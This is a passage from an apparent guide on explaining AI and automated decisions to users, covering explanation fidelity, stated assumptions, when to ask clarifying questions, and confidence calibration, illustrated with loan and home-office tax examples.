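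In a follow-up experiment reported in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested how accurate and complete an explanation has to be. They called an explanation sound if each part of it is true of the system, and complete if it covers all of the system. They gave 17 people music recommendations with explanations on paper that varied in soundness and completeness. Explanations high in both produced three of the four best scores for understanding. Sound but incomplete explanations produced some of the worst, perhaps because people pored over one complicated sheet and neglected the rest. People whose explanations were complete but oversimplified understood the system fairly well but trusted the explanations least. One of them couldn't see why the sheet repeatedly mentioned loudness but never energy.

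Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive at best. The most useful observation is that all 17 participants at some point assumed the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although one of the sheets listed everything it used. An account should therefore name the things that users are likely to think the system considers but that it ignores.

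The participants also had up to two hours for the task, which an applicant reading a refusal on a phone does not have. A more recent experiment suggests a compromise, in which the explanation starts with a few lines and the reader can open the rest. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), 32 people read about the data behind a property recommendation tool, either in summary or in detail, and either all at once or in steps. They then wrote a critique of the tool. People wrote the best critiques after reading the detail in steps, which took about as much mental effort as the summaries. Detail all at once was not consistently better than a summary. People preferred the summaries, so designers relying on a satisfaction survey would have picked the wrong design. This experiment was small too, and a good critique isn't the same as a correct prediction.

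### Writing the account

The work starts from the users' mistakes, because a correct description that leaves those mistakes alone changes nothing they do.

1. List what users wrongly expect. The lender could ask ten applicants how they think it decides. Some will probably say that changing jobs counts against them, or that a long history with the bank helps.
2. Choose the few facts that correct those expectations. Here they are the three factors, the direction in which each one works, the threshold, and the absence of job history and loyalty from the formula.
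3. Simplify. "We look at your income, your debt-to-income ratio and your missed payments. More income helps, and more debt or missed payments hurt. You need 500 points. Your job history and your time as a customer make no difference."
4. Check the predictions. The lender takes some real cases, works out what a reader of the account would expect, and compares that with what the system does.

The fourth step shows that this account predicts the direction of a change but not whether the change will be enough, so a reader cannot tell which side of 500 a new application would fall on. The lender could publish the whole formula, which has only four numbers and would predict every case. If it wants to keep the weights secret, or if it uses a model nobody can interpret, it might instead offer a rule of thumb, such as "We approve people with a debt ratio below 40% and no missed payments."

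### Fidelity

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the simplified account and the system give the same result. Suppose that the lender tries its rule of thumb on 1,000 past applications, with these invented results:

| | System approves | System refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule predicts approval | 570 | 50 |
| Rule predicts refusal | 30 | 350 |

The rule and the system agree on 570 + 350 = 920 applications, so the fidelity is 92%. Fidelity doesn't measure whether the decisions were right, because a rule can match a bad system perfectly.

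The fidelity figure also needs a baseline. The system approves 600 of the 1,000, so a "rule" that everyone gets a loan already has a fidelity of 60%. At a lender that approves 95% of applicants, the same rule would reach 95%. Here, it disagrees with the system in 40% of cases. The rule of thumb removes 32 of those 40 percentage points, or 80%, which is a fairer measure of how much it explains.

The average can also hide where the disagreements fall. They are likely to be close to the threshold, where applicants most need to know what would happen. If 150 of the applicants scored between 480 and 520, and 60 of the 80 disagreements were among them, fidelity in that range would be only 60%.

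### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against such approximations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). A simplified model can't agree with the original everywhere, because then it could replace the original. So it must be wrong about some cases, and a reader can't tell which. Rudin argued that if one explanation in ten is wrong, people can't fully trust any of them, or the system they explain.

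Rudin's example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that the dependence on race might exist only in the simple model, since COMPAS probably treats age in a way that model couldn't capture.

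The rule of thumb for the loan goes wrong in this way. The refused applicant has a debt ratio of 42%, which is too high under the rule even if the mistaken missed payment is removed. But removing it would raise the score to 510 under the formula and bring approval. An applicant who believed the rule would have no reason to correct the record. The rule is also wrong about the sister, who got the loan despite a missed payment.

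Rudin's remedy is to use a model simple enough to show in full. Rudin contends that a carefully built simple model often predicts about as well as a complicated one on data such as credit records. The remedy is hard to dispute for a lender with three factors. Where the complicated model is more accurate, London's argument for putting accuracy before explanation counts against the remedy. It can't be used for a chat assistant, because nobody can write a short formula that answers tax questions in prose.

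A lender that keeps its complicated model and explains it with a simpler rule can check the rule before showing it to an applicant. It can run both the rule and the model on the application, and on versions with a few likely changes, such as a corrected payment record, and withhold the rule if the results disagree. The rule could still mislead the applicant about changes the lender didn't test.

A better reply is that a simplified account needn't be an approximation. "Missed payments lower the score" leaves out a great deal but is always consistent with the formula. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, it is sound but incomplete. Rudin's objection applies to unsound accounts, such as the rule of thumb. The distrust of the oversimplified sheets in the music experiment suggests that users sometimes notice the problem themselves. So the writer should simplify by leaving things out and say so, rather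 than substitute a neater rule that the system doesn't follow. The drawback is that readers can predict less, as the lender's account of its three factors showed.

### What to tell users about a chat assistant

Many people misunderstand how a chat assistant produces its answers. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) draws on an August 2025 poll of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. In the poll, 45% thought that a tool like ChatGPT answers a question by looking up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. Someone who thinks the answer came from a database has good reason to trust the $750 for the home office, since somebody would presumably have checked a stored answer.

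Memory also confuses users. In interviews reported in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), many admitted having no clear idea how it works. Some thought that the assistant forgets everything when a conversation ends, and opened a new chat to clear a bad instruction. Others thought memory was part of the training data. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) separates three things called memory: what training left in the network, which ordinary use doesn't change; the text that the model receives with the current question; and records that the product stores elsewhere and inserts into that text when they seem relevant. Opening a new chat clears the conversation but not the stored records. If the home-office user once mentioned being self-employed and has since taken a job, the old note may still affect the answer.

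Six facts correct most of these expectations. The wording is for an invented version of the home-office answer.

| Fact | Expectation it corrects | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| It generates text | It looks up a stored answer | "A language model composed this answer." |
| Whether it searched | It checked the current rules | "No web search for this answer." |
| Documents | It read every file I have ever uploaded | "Document supplied: the IRS page you uploaded today." |
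| Memory | A new chat starts from nothing | "Saved note supplied: 'self-employed'." |
| Standing instructions | Only my question shapes the answer | "The company has instructed the assistant to keep answers short." |
| Variation | The same question always gets the same answer | "If you ask again, the answer may differ." |

The software around the model should fill in these lines from its own records. A log can show whether a search ran and which files went in, while Zhou and colleagues found that a model's own statements about what influenced it are unreliable. The word "supplied" is accurate because a log shows that the model received the note but not that the note changed the answer.

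A simplified account should state most prominently whether the assistant searched. Lin criticises academic publishers for warning authors that a model's knowledge ends when its training data does, as if that also limited what the whole product could find out. On FreshQA, a question set that includes facts which change over time, adding search results raised the accuracy of the older model GPT-4 by between 32.6% and 49.0%. A user who knows that the assistant did not search can predict that a figure which changes every year may be out of date.

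The line about variation addresses a different reaction. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical answers. People with a background in computing, or long experience of language models, treated these answers as errors and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced them of its own accord, and found them uncanny. Telling novices that the software picks each piece of text from a range of probable ones gives them a more ordinary and more accurate explanation.

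Details about a particular search do little for users who don't understand how the system works in general. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025), 16 people searched with four chat interfaces. One showed only the answer, another added the sources, a third also showed the search query the system had written, and the fourth showed all of this plus a line stating whether the answer was in the sources. The additions lowered satisfaction and made the system easier to interpret only for people whose mental models were already more complete. The participants were mostly young people with master's degrees who rated their technical knowledge highly, yet most of them couldn't explain an individual search. The general public would probably find an unexplained search query even less helpful, so the sentence on how the assistant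 works should come before the details.

### How descriptions change beliefs and reliance

The words an interface uses for the system also matter. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed three groups of people different videos, each under five minutes long. The first video explained how language models generate text and presented them as machines, the second presented them as tools for certain tasks, and the third presented them as potential companions. A fourth group saw no video. All 470 people then rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

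The companion video raised the average rating from 2.40 to 2.76. The increase remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities the video mentioned, so people were drawing conclusions beyond what they had heard. The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings. People who saw any of the videos were more confident in their ratings than those who saw none.

Nine months later, in August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people, who also answered factual questions with help from a fictional assistant. The effect on beliefs was the same, but overall reliance hardly changed. People gave the assistant's answer about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. Reliance differed only when the assistant's answer contradicted itself, such as a yes followed by a reason for no. People overall followed 62% of these answers, while those who had seen the machine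 video followed 57%.

A self-contradiction is a good reason to check an answer, but more suspicion of contradictory answers need not have led to better decisions, because the researchers had arranged for half of them to be right. Nor was there strong evidence that people relied less on wrong answers than on right ones. Explaining the mechanism therefore looks like a small success at most. A general account of how the system works can make users more cautious, but it doesn't tell them which answer is wrong. The case for avoiding companion language depends more on accuracy than on any measured effect on reliance.

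### When an account makes people less likely to appeal

An account of how a system works can have a larger effect on people who have just had a decision go against them. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes a study at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin that asked 859 UK adults to imagine a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

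| On a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached this recommendation) |

Explanations built trust by making the process seem fair and, above all, by making people feel that the court respected them. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanation and trust. This finding fits earlier experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. People in those experiments thought human judges were fairer than AI judges, but the gap was smaller when the AI decisions were easier to interpret.

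This is good for a court, because hopeless appeals cost the losing side money and delay everyone else's case. If the process is sound, people who come to trust it have also learned something true. Being treated with respect is valuable in itself, too.

Whether fewer appeals are a benefit depends on which appeals are prevented. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 rulings are wrong, and that 60% of the losers appeal whether the ruling was right or wrong. That makes 540 hopeless appeals and 60 justified ones. If an account of the AI lowers the rate to 50% for both groups, it prevents 90 hopeless appeals but leaves 10 more wrong rulings standing. These numbers are invented, and the study measured intentions in an imagined case. A general description of the AI is the same for right and wrong rulings, so there is little reason to expect it to discourage only the hopeless appeals. The 10 lost justified appeals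 matter because, according to *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, contesting a decision corrects errors and respects the dignity of the person contesting it. By that standard, an explanation that makes people feel respected but less likely to appeal is at best a mixed benefit.

*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Górski, Kolářová and Schmude, 2025) recommends giving people a justification as well as a description of the system. But a persuasive justification could discourage people from appealing, just as a description does.

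The court can give a more useful explanation by including facts that matter in some cases but not others. For example, it could say, "The AI summarised the written documents for the judge. It had no access to what witnesses said in court." This gives litigants something to check if their case depended on a witness, but not if it rested entirely on documents. A general statement such as "The AI compares your case with earlier rulings" may reassure all losing litigants equally, whatever their case involved.

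## Stating the assumptions behind an output

A system can process its information correctly and still give a user the wrong answer. Suppose €8,360 of the refused applicant's yearly debt payments go towards a car loan shared with a partner, and the applicant owes only half. The lender's formula counted the whole loan. Counting only half lowers the debt ratio from 42% to 31% and raises the score from 470 to 503, which is enough for approval.

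Only the applicant knows how the partners split the car loan, and the applicant has no reason to mention it unless the lender says it counted the whole loan. A stated assumption, such as "this counts all of your car loan", gives that applicant something to confirm or correct, whereas a stated limit describes the score in general.

### Where assumptions come from

| Source | Refused loan | Home-office answer |
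|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the request | The applicant wants this amount and no less | "Deduct" refers to US federal income tax |
| The user's situation | €38,000 is the applicant's whole income | The user is self-employed |
| Missing or ambiguous data | The applicant owes all of every loan in their name | The business uses the whole 150 square feet |
| Date and state of the world | The credit file is up to date | The rate of $5 still applies |
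| Goal | The applicant wants a decision now, even a refusal | The user prefers simple paperwork to a larger deduction |
| Context the user cannot see | The lender's software fills blank fields with averages | A saved note or the operator's instructions shaped the answer |

People are poor at supplying these facts unprompted. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that they often leave out whatever seems obvious to them, even when the request has several reasonable readings. Someone asking about a home office, for example, may not think to mention that they are self-employed.

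In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what researchers leave out of their questions to an AI research agent. For two weeks, three junior researchers asked the agent questions from their own work and rewrote any question that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit such as a period or place, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. The sample is small and the study left out questions that worked the first time, but the categories are a reasonable start for listing what a chat assistant may have guessed.

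### Finding the assumptions that matter

Every output rests on countless assumptions, and most of them make no difference. Four steps find the ones to show:

1. List the candidates, going through the six sources in turn.
2. Change each one to a realistic alternative and produce the output again.
3. Keep those that change the output enough to affect what the user would do.
4. State each one beside the part of the output that depends on it.

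For the loan, the second step only takes arithmetic:

| Assumption | Realistic alternative | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant owes all of the car loan | Owes half | 503 | Approved |
| The missed payment is the applicant's | Belongs to someone else | 510 | Approved |
| €38,000 is the whole income | Another €5,000 from a second job | 495 | Refused |
| The credit file is up to date | Has paid off a card costing €75 a month | 477 | Refused |
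| The applicant still has the same job | Has changed jobs at the same salary | 470 | Refused |

The first two clearly belong in the explanation, and the last can be left out. Neither the second job nor the paid-off card changes the result alone, but an applicant with both would score 501 and get the loan. Changing one assumption at a time misses such cases, so the lender should also change the most likely pairs together when a score is close to the threshold.

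Beside the debt ratio, the lender could write, "This counts every loan in your name in full. If you owe only part of one, tell us and we will score you again." But many lenders count joint loans in full on purpose, because each borrower may be liable for the whole debt. A lender that does this should tell applicants it is a policy, because proof of who pays what will not change it.

For the chat answer, the conditions on the IRS page supply much of the list. (The costs and earnings in the table are invented.)

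| Assumption | Realistic alternative | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| The user files a US federal return | Pays tax only in another country | This rule doesn't apply |
| The user is self-employed | Is an employee | $0 |
| The room serves only the business | Is also the guest bedroom | $0 |
| The business earned enough from the room's use, after expenses | Earned $400 | $400 |
| The user wants the simplified method | Deducts a tenth of $20,000 in actual home costs | $2,000 |

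Where no published rule settles the matter, the developer has to rerun the model several times with the changed fact added to the question.

All five alternatives change the figure. Employment and exclusive use probably affect the most people, so they should come first: "If you are self-employed and use the room only for business, you can deduct $750 on your US federal return under the simplified method. Deducting a share of your actual costs may give you more." The limit on earnings can follow in a second line.

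### Ask, assume or answer both ways

An assistant can also ask the user before it answers. A simple rule is to ask when

p × C > q

where p is the chance that the assumption is wrong, C is the cost to the user if it is, and q is the cost of the question. If no plausible reply would change the output, C is zero and the question wastes the user's time. A lender needn't ask about joint loans if an applicant would be refused even without any debts.

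Suppose 20% of the people who ask about a home office are employees. An employee who wrongly claims $750 later repays the tax with interest and spends an evening correcting the return, for a total cost of $150. Answering a question costs the user $2 in time and annoyance. Then p × C is $30, which is more than $2, so the assistant should ask. If the user only wants a rough figure for a budget, a mistake might cost $5. Then p × C is only $1, and it is better to assume.

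These are the expected costs of four ways to handle the tax return, again with invented numbers:

| What the assistant does | Expected cost per user |
|---|---|
| Assumes silently | 0.20 × $150 = $30 |
| States the assumption, and 60% of employees notice it | 0.20 × 0.40 × $150 = $12 |
| Asks first | $2 |
| Gives both answers, with $0.20 of extra reading, and 1% of users pick the wrong one | $0.20 + 0.01 × $150 = $1.70 |

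Stating the assumption is much better than silence, but it only helps if readers notice it. Two conditional answers, "$750 if you are self-employed, nothing if you are an employee", are slightly better here than asking the user, because both are short and nearly everyone knows which group they are in. That advantage disappears if each answer is a ten-page report, and it soon disappears as the number of unknowns grows, since three yes-or-no questions make eight combinations. If users may not know the fact themselves, such as whether they count as an employee or a contractor, the assistant should explain how to tell, not just ask.

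The numbers are hard to estimate, and the company running the assistant has a reason to estimate them badly, because it may lose a customer by asking an annoying question, while the user bears the consequences of a wrong tax return.

### How questions affect users

Asking can have a side effect that the rule leaves out. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people consulted a simulated assistant about everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Each decision came with three firm requirements and three open preferences. Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before seeing a recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation straight away. Everyone made three decisions, with one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. For example, a user who needed a lock installed within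 a week and preferred to do it themselves might get a self-installation kit that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They checked less and were more willing to accept answers, whether correct or faulty. Explanations had a similar effect on acceptance in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The questions don't seem to have made people worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones, since the gap in acceptance between the two was 22 points without questions and 24 with them. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because answers given after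 questions fitted the person's stated preferences, while the other group got an option picked at random.

People accepted 60% of the faulty answers when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. They also described the error less often, in 23% of cases compared with 37%. Apparently people regard a topic as settled once they have discussed it. After asking about employment, an assistant should therefore still show the other conditions, including those closely related to employment.

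The rule can include this side effect as an added cost. If one answer in ten contains some other mistake that costs $50, and a question makes people 13 percentage points more likely to accept it, the cost of asking rises by 0.10 × 0.13 × $50 = $0.65, from $2 to $2.65, still far below $30. The added cost would matter for a trivial question or a system that makes many expensive mistakes.

These questions were about preferences and had no wrong answer, so people may react differently to a factual question such as "Are you self-employed?" There is even less evidence on stated assumptions. The example's figure of 60% of employees noticing the assumption is a guess, and there is hardly any research on what the real figure would be or which wording would raise it. A company that relies on stated assumptions should measure this with its own users.

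### Whether models notice what is missing

An assistant can ask about a gap in a question, or mention it, only if it notices the gap. Wen and colleagues tested this with research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a long answer with citations. They took detailed questions from three test sets and removed limits, technical terms and preferences, separately and together. They then ran three agents on both versions and scored every answer against what the full question asked for.

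With everything removed, the scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test set. The citations supported the claims about as well as before. In one case, the full question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the operation wasn't mentioned, one agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score dropped from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader who checked the citations might find nothing wrong with that answer, although it was about a different problem.

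In 48% to 93% of runs on the most reduced questions, the agents gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two agents did so in at most 2%. The public version of DR Tulu, one of those two, can't hold a conversation, so asking a question would have been of little use. Newer models may do better.

In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed no gap. This does not show that stating assumptions does harm. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is serious, and the gaps they overlook may be easy to fill by guessing. The scoring also gives no credit for making a wrong guess visible, although a user who sees one can correct it in a single line.

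The full title of *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) states that language models "recognize ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions", so failing to notice ambiguity is only part of the problem. A stronger model also can't always make up for missing information. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested 20 combinations of model and agent software on tasks with information left out. When the missing information was a constraint, all 20 had the same success rate, though their success rates differed widely on complete instructions.

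Asking more questions does not always improve the output. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), models questioned a simulated user before a programming task. Results often stopped improving or got worse as the number of questions rose, because the extra replies filled the model's input with irrelevant or unusable information. This is a reason to ask the one question with the highest p × C rather than work through a form.

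### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and "Express uncertainty" among the guidelines in an early 2025 version. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the version of 29 October 2026, says that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions.

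*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, describes a section on context in the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Under that section, the model should disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be expensive. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed. In the rule for asking, C is large in this case even if p is small.

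The model should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. For the home office, the explanation could be "You told the assistant in March that you are self-employed" or "The assistant took you to be self-employed because you asked about a home office", depending on where the assumption came from. The user then knows whether to check if the assumption is out of date or if it was wrong from the start.

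According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model facing an ambiguous request should cover the possible readings if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. This allows for conditional answers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Spec's idea of honesty includes the model being truthful about what it is uncertain of.

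Instructions that the user can't see are harder to handle. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models not to follow an operator's instructions silently if that would mislead the user, unless the operator had marked them as confidential. For example, if the operator permits only metric units and the user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say that it can't use miles and then give the distance in kilometres. Because of the exception for confidential instructions, some assumptions may stay hidden by design.

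Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is its constitution for Claude models, and the January 2026 version covers similar topics. Claude should look for the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. It should also express exactly as much confidence as it has. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action.

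Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI admits, as KIberblick notes, that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A designer who needs the assistant to ask about employment should therefore build that question into the product and test it.

### How stated assumptions fail

Listing every assumption is an easy mistake to make. If an answer says it assumes a US return, the current tax year, a correctly measured room, self-employment and six other things, users will pay little attention to any of them. Ranking assumptions by p × C, the probability that an assumption is wrong times the cost to the user if it is, helps shorten the list. An assumption that is wrong for 20% of users at a cost of $150 each scores $30, and one that is wrong for 1% at the same cost scores $1.50. The first belongs in the answer, and the second can go behind a link.

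Where an assumption appears also affects whether the user reads it. An assistant might open with "You can deduct $750", explain for three paragraphs where to enter the figure, and close with "This assumes that you are self-employed." An employee who only wanted the number would have stopped reading by then. Putting the condition first, as in "If you are self-employed, you can deduct $750", makes it hard to read the figure without it. The condition also stays attached when somebody copies the sentence into an email.

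The hardest assumptions to state are those the model made but cannot report. A model that has mostly seen American tax questions may treat a question as American without representing that as a choice. If the user asks what it assumed, the reply is new text with the same weaknesses as other self-explanations. Wen and colleagues found signs of such unstated assumptions in the agents' searches. When a question lacked detail, a larger share of the search words came from neither the question nor the documents the agent had found, so the model had probably supplied them from its training. They suggest using that share as a warning sign that information is missing.

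Rerunning the question with changed facts tests only the assumptions someone has already thought of. Developers can find others outside the model, in the conditions of official rules and in users' corrections. For assumptions that are still missed, the interface can at least show which facts the system was given: "The only fact supplied was the size of the room, 150 square feet." An employee who reads that can see that the system had no information about their job.

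## Stating limits and how sure the system is

An employee who reads "if you are self-employed, you can deduct $750" knows to ignore the figure. Stated limits help a self-employed reader decide whether to believe it, because an output can be wrong even when everything the system assumed is true.

### Three statements that people confuse

"How reliable is this?" can have three different answers. The figures in the table are invented.

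| Statement | Refused loan | Home-office answer |
|---|---|---|
| How sure the system is of this output | "The model puts your chance of repaying at 81%." | "The assistant is 95% sure of this figure." |
| How often it is right on cases like this one | "Of past borrowers who scored between 460 and 480, 80 in 100 repaid." | "In our tests, 9 in 10 answers about home offices were right." |
| What it cannot do at all | "The score takes no account of why you missed a payment." | "The assistant cannot see your tax return." |

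An assistant can report 95% confidence in its answer to a type of question that it gets wrong 40% of the time. A confidence percentage also can't make up for a fact the assistant has no access to.

An assistant that gives a percentage also has to state what the percentage covers. Suppose the assistant has a 99% chance of being right about the rate and the multiplication, and 20% of the people who ask are employees. For a self-employed user who meets the other conditions, $750 is 99% likely to be right. If the assistant doesn't know whether the user is an employee or self-employed, the chance is at most 0.99 × 0.80, or about 79%. Writing only "$750, 99% sure" would then overstate the chance that the figure is right for that user, because the 99% covers only the rate and the multiplication.

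A lender might prefer to say nothing because, if 80 in 100 borrowers at this score repay, most of the people it refuses at this score would probably have repaid too. The lender refuses them because 20 defaults cost more than 80 good loans earn. This policy is defensible, but telling an applicant "the model is 81% sure" would hide it, since the applicant couldn't tell whether the 81% referred to repayment or default.

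### Calibration

Confidence figures are calibrated if outputs marked "80% sure" are right 80% of the time, and the same holds at every other level. If an assistant marks 100 answers "80% sure" and only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. No one can tell this from a single answer, because even a calibrated assistant gets one in five of these wrong.

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use to compare models with people. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

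error = sum over groups m of (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. With 100 more answers added to the example:

| Confidence shown | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap in points | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 20 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 | 1.0 |
| All | 200 | 136 | 68% | | 12.5 |

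The average error is 12.5 points, but this figure doesn't include the direction of the gaps. This assistant is overconfident when its stated confidence is high and slightly underconfident when it is low.

An assistant can also easily have zero calibration error without helping users choose which answers to doubt. The assistant in the table is right 68% of the time, so it would have no calibration error if it marked every answer "68% sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. This assistant scores about 0.66, counting ties as half.

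Calibration is the easier of the two to fix. Once the developer has the table, the software can display "60%" wherever the model outputs 80%. This corrects the number but doesn't make it any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Where a confidence figure can come from

Many scoring models compute a probability, such as the chance of default, which a developer can compare with how often past borrowers defaulted. A language model computes probabilities for pieces of text, which are harder to interpret. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to one. For short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". These figures separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with scores between 0.75 and 0.78, but they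 were not well calibrated. Two models were overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, and a third was somewhat underconfident on the short answers. The method is harder to apply to a paragraph of advice, because a low probability for one word may only mean that the model had several good ways to phrase the sentence.

A developer can estimate how sure a model is without access to the neural network by asking the same question ten times and counting how many answers match. But a consistent mistake looks like certainty. An assistant that always assumes people are self-employed will tell an employee "$750" all ten times. Some developers reword the question each time, but Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, object that this takes a lot of computing and mixes the model's uncertainty with the effects of the rewording.

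The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is, but the reply has the same weaknesses as other self-explanations. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites evidence that models are less likely to explain probabilities when the situation is more severe or the user sounds anxious, which is when people most need them. Newer models may do better, but a developer should test how accurate their stated confidence is before displaying it.

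A track record counts how often the system was right on similar past cases. It is the best starting point because it rests on results, but somebody has to decide which cases count as similar. The refused applicant has a score near 470, one missed payment and a debt ratio above 40%, and the groups of past borrowers who share each of these traits may have different repayment rates. The record also leaves out refused applicants. Borrowers who got a loan despite a score of 470 probably had something in their favour that an officer noticed, so "80 in 100 repaid" may be too optimistic for those the lender refused. A record also describes only one version of a system, so the developer has to run the tests again after an update.

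### What the model knows and what people think it knows

Users don't see the probabilities or the record, so they judge an answer by how it reads. In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Their estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60 at separating right answers from wrong ones, barely better than chance and far below the models' own probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy.

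In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that said "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", at three different lengths. The wording strongly affected people's estimates, as it should. The experiment also found, as mentioned earlier, that longer explanations made people more confident but did not improve their judgement. People scored 0.54 at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (a median of 115 words for one model) and 0.57 with bare statements such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

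The researchers then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's probability. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The result is encouraging for designers, but the analysis only simulates an assistant that always hedges accurately, and no participant used one. The questions also came from a selection on which the models were right 50% to 63% of the time.

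### Why better-calibrated trust may not improve decisions

The matched wording helped people judge when to doubt the model, but it did not help them answer the multiple-choice questions. They mostly kept the model's answers, and when they changed one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found much the same with a scoring model. They asked 72 people to guess from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether somebody in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000. Each person made 40 guesses, and after each one could keep their own or take the model's. Some saw a message that the model was "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". When the figure was above 80%, people who saw it took the model's guess more often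 than people who didn't. People who didn't see the message trusted the model about equally in easy and hard cases. The message calibrated people's trust but didn't make their final guesses more accurate.

The reason was that people and the model struggled with the same cases. People were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model was ahead at every level of confidence. Doubting it in the hard cases meant replacing a poor guess with a worse one. (Another nine people saw a chart of factor influence instead of the message, and it did not calibrate their trust, though nine is too few to settle the matter.)

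A confidence figure is therefore most useful to someone who can check the output when the figure is low. The loan officer can ask for a payslip, and the home-office user can open the IRS page. If a user has no way to check an output the system is "60% sure" of, the system should also name a person they can ask.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) adds a correction to a calibrated model and reports better decisions. The correction comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities. But the corrected figure may no longer be the true one. For example, a lender that displays "9 in 10" for a record of 8 in 10, because people underrate large chances, is telling the applicant something false.

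### Percentages and phrases

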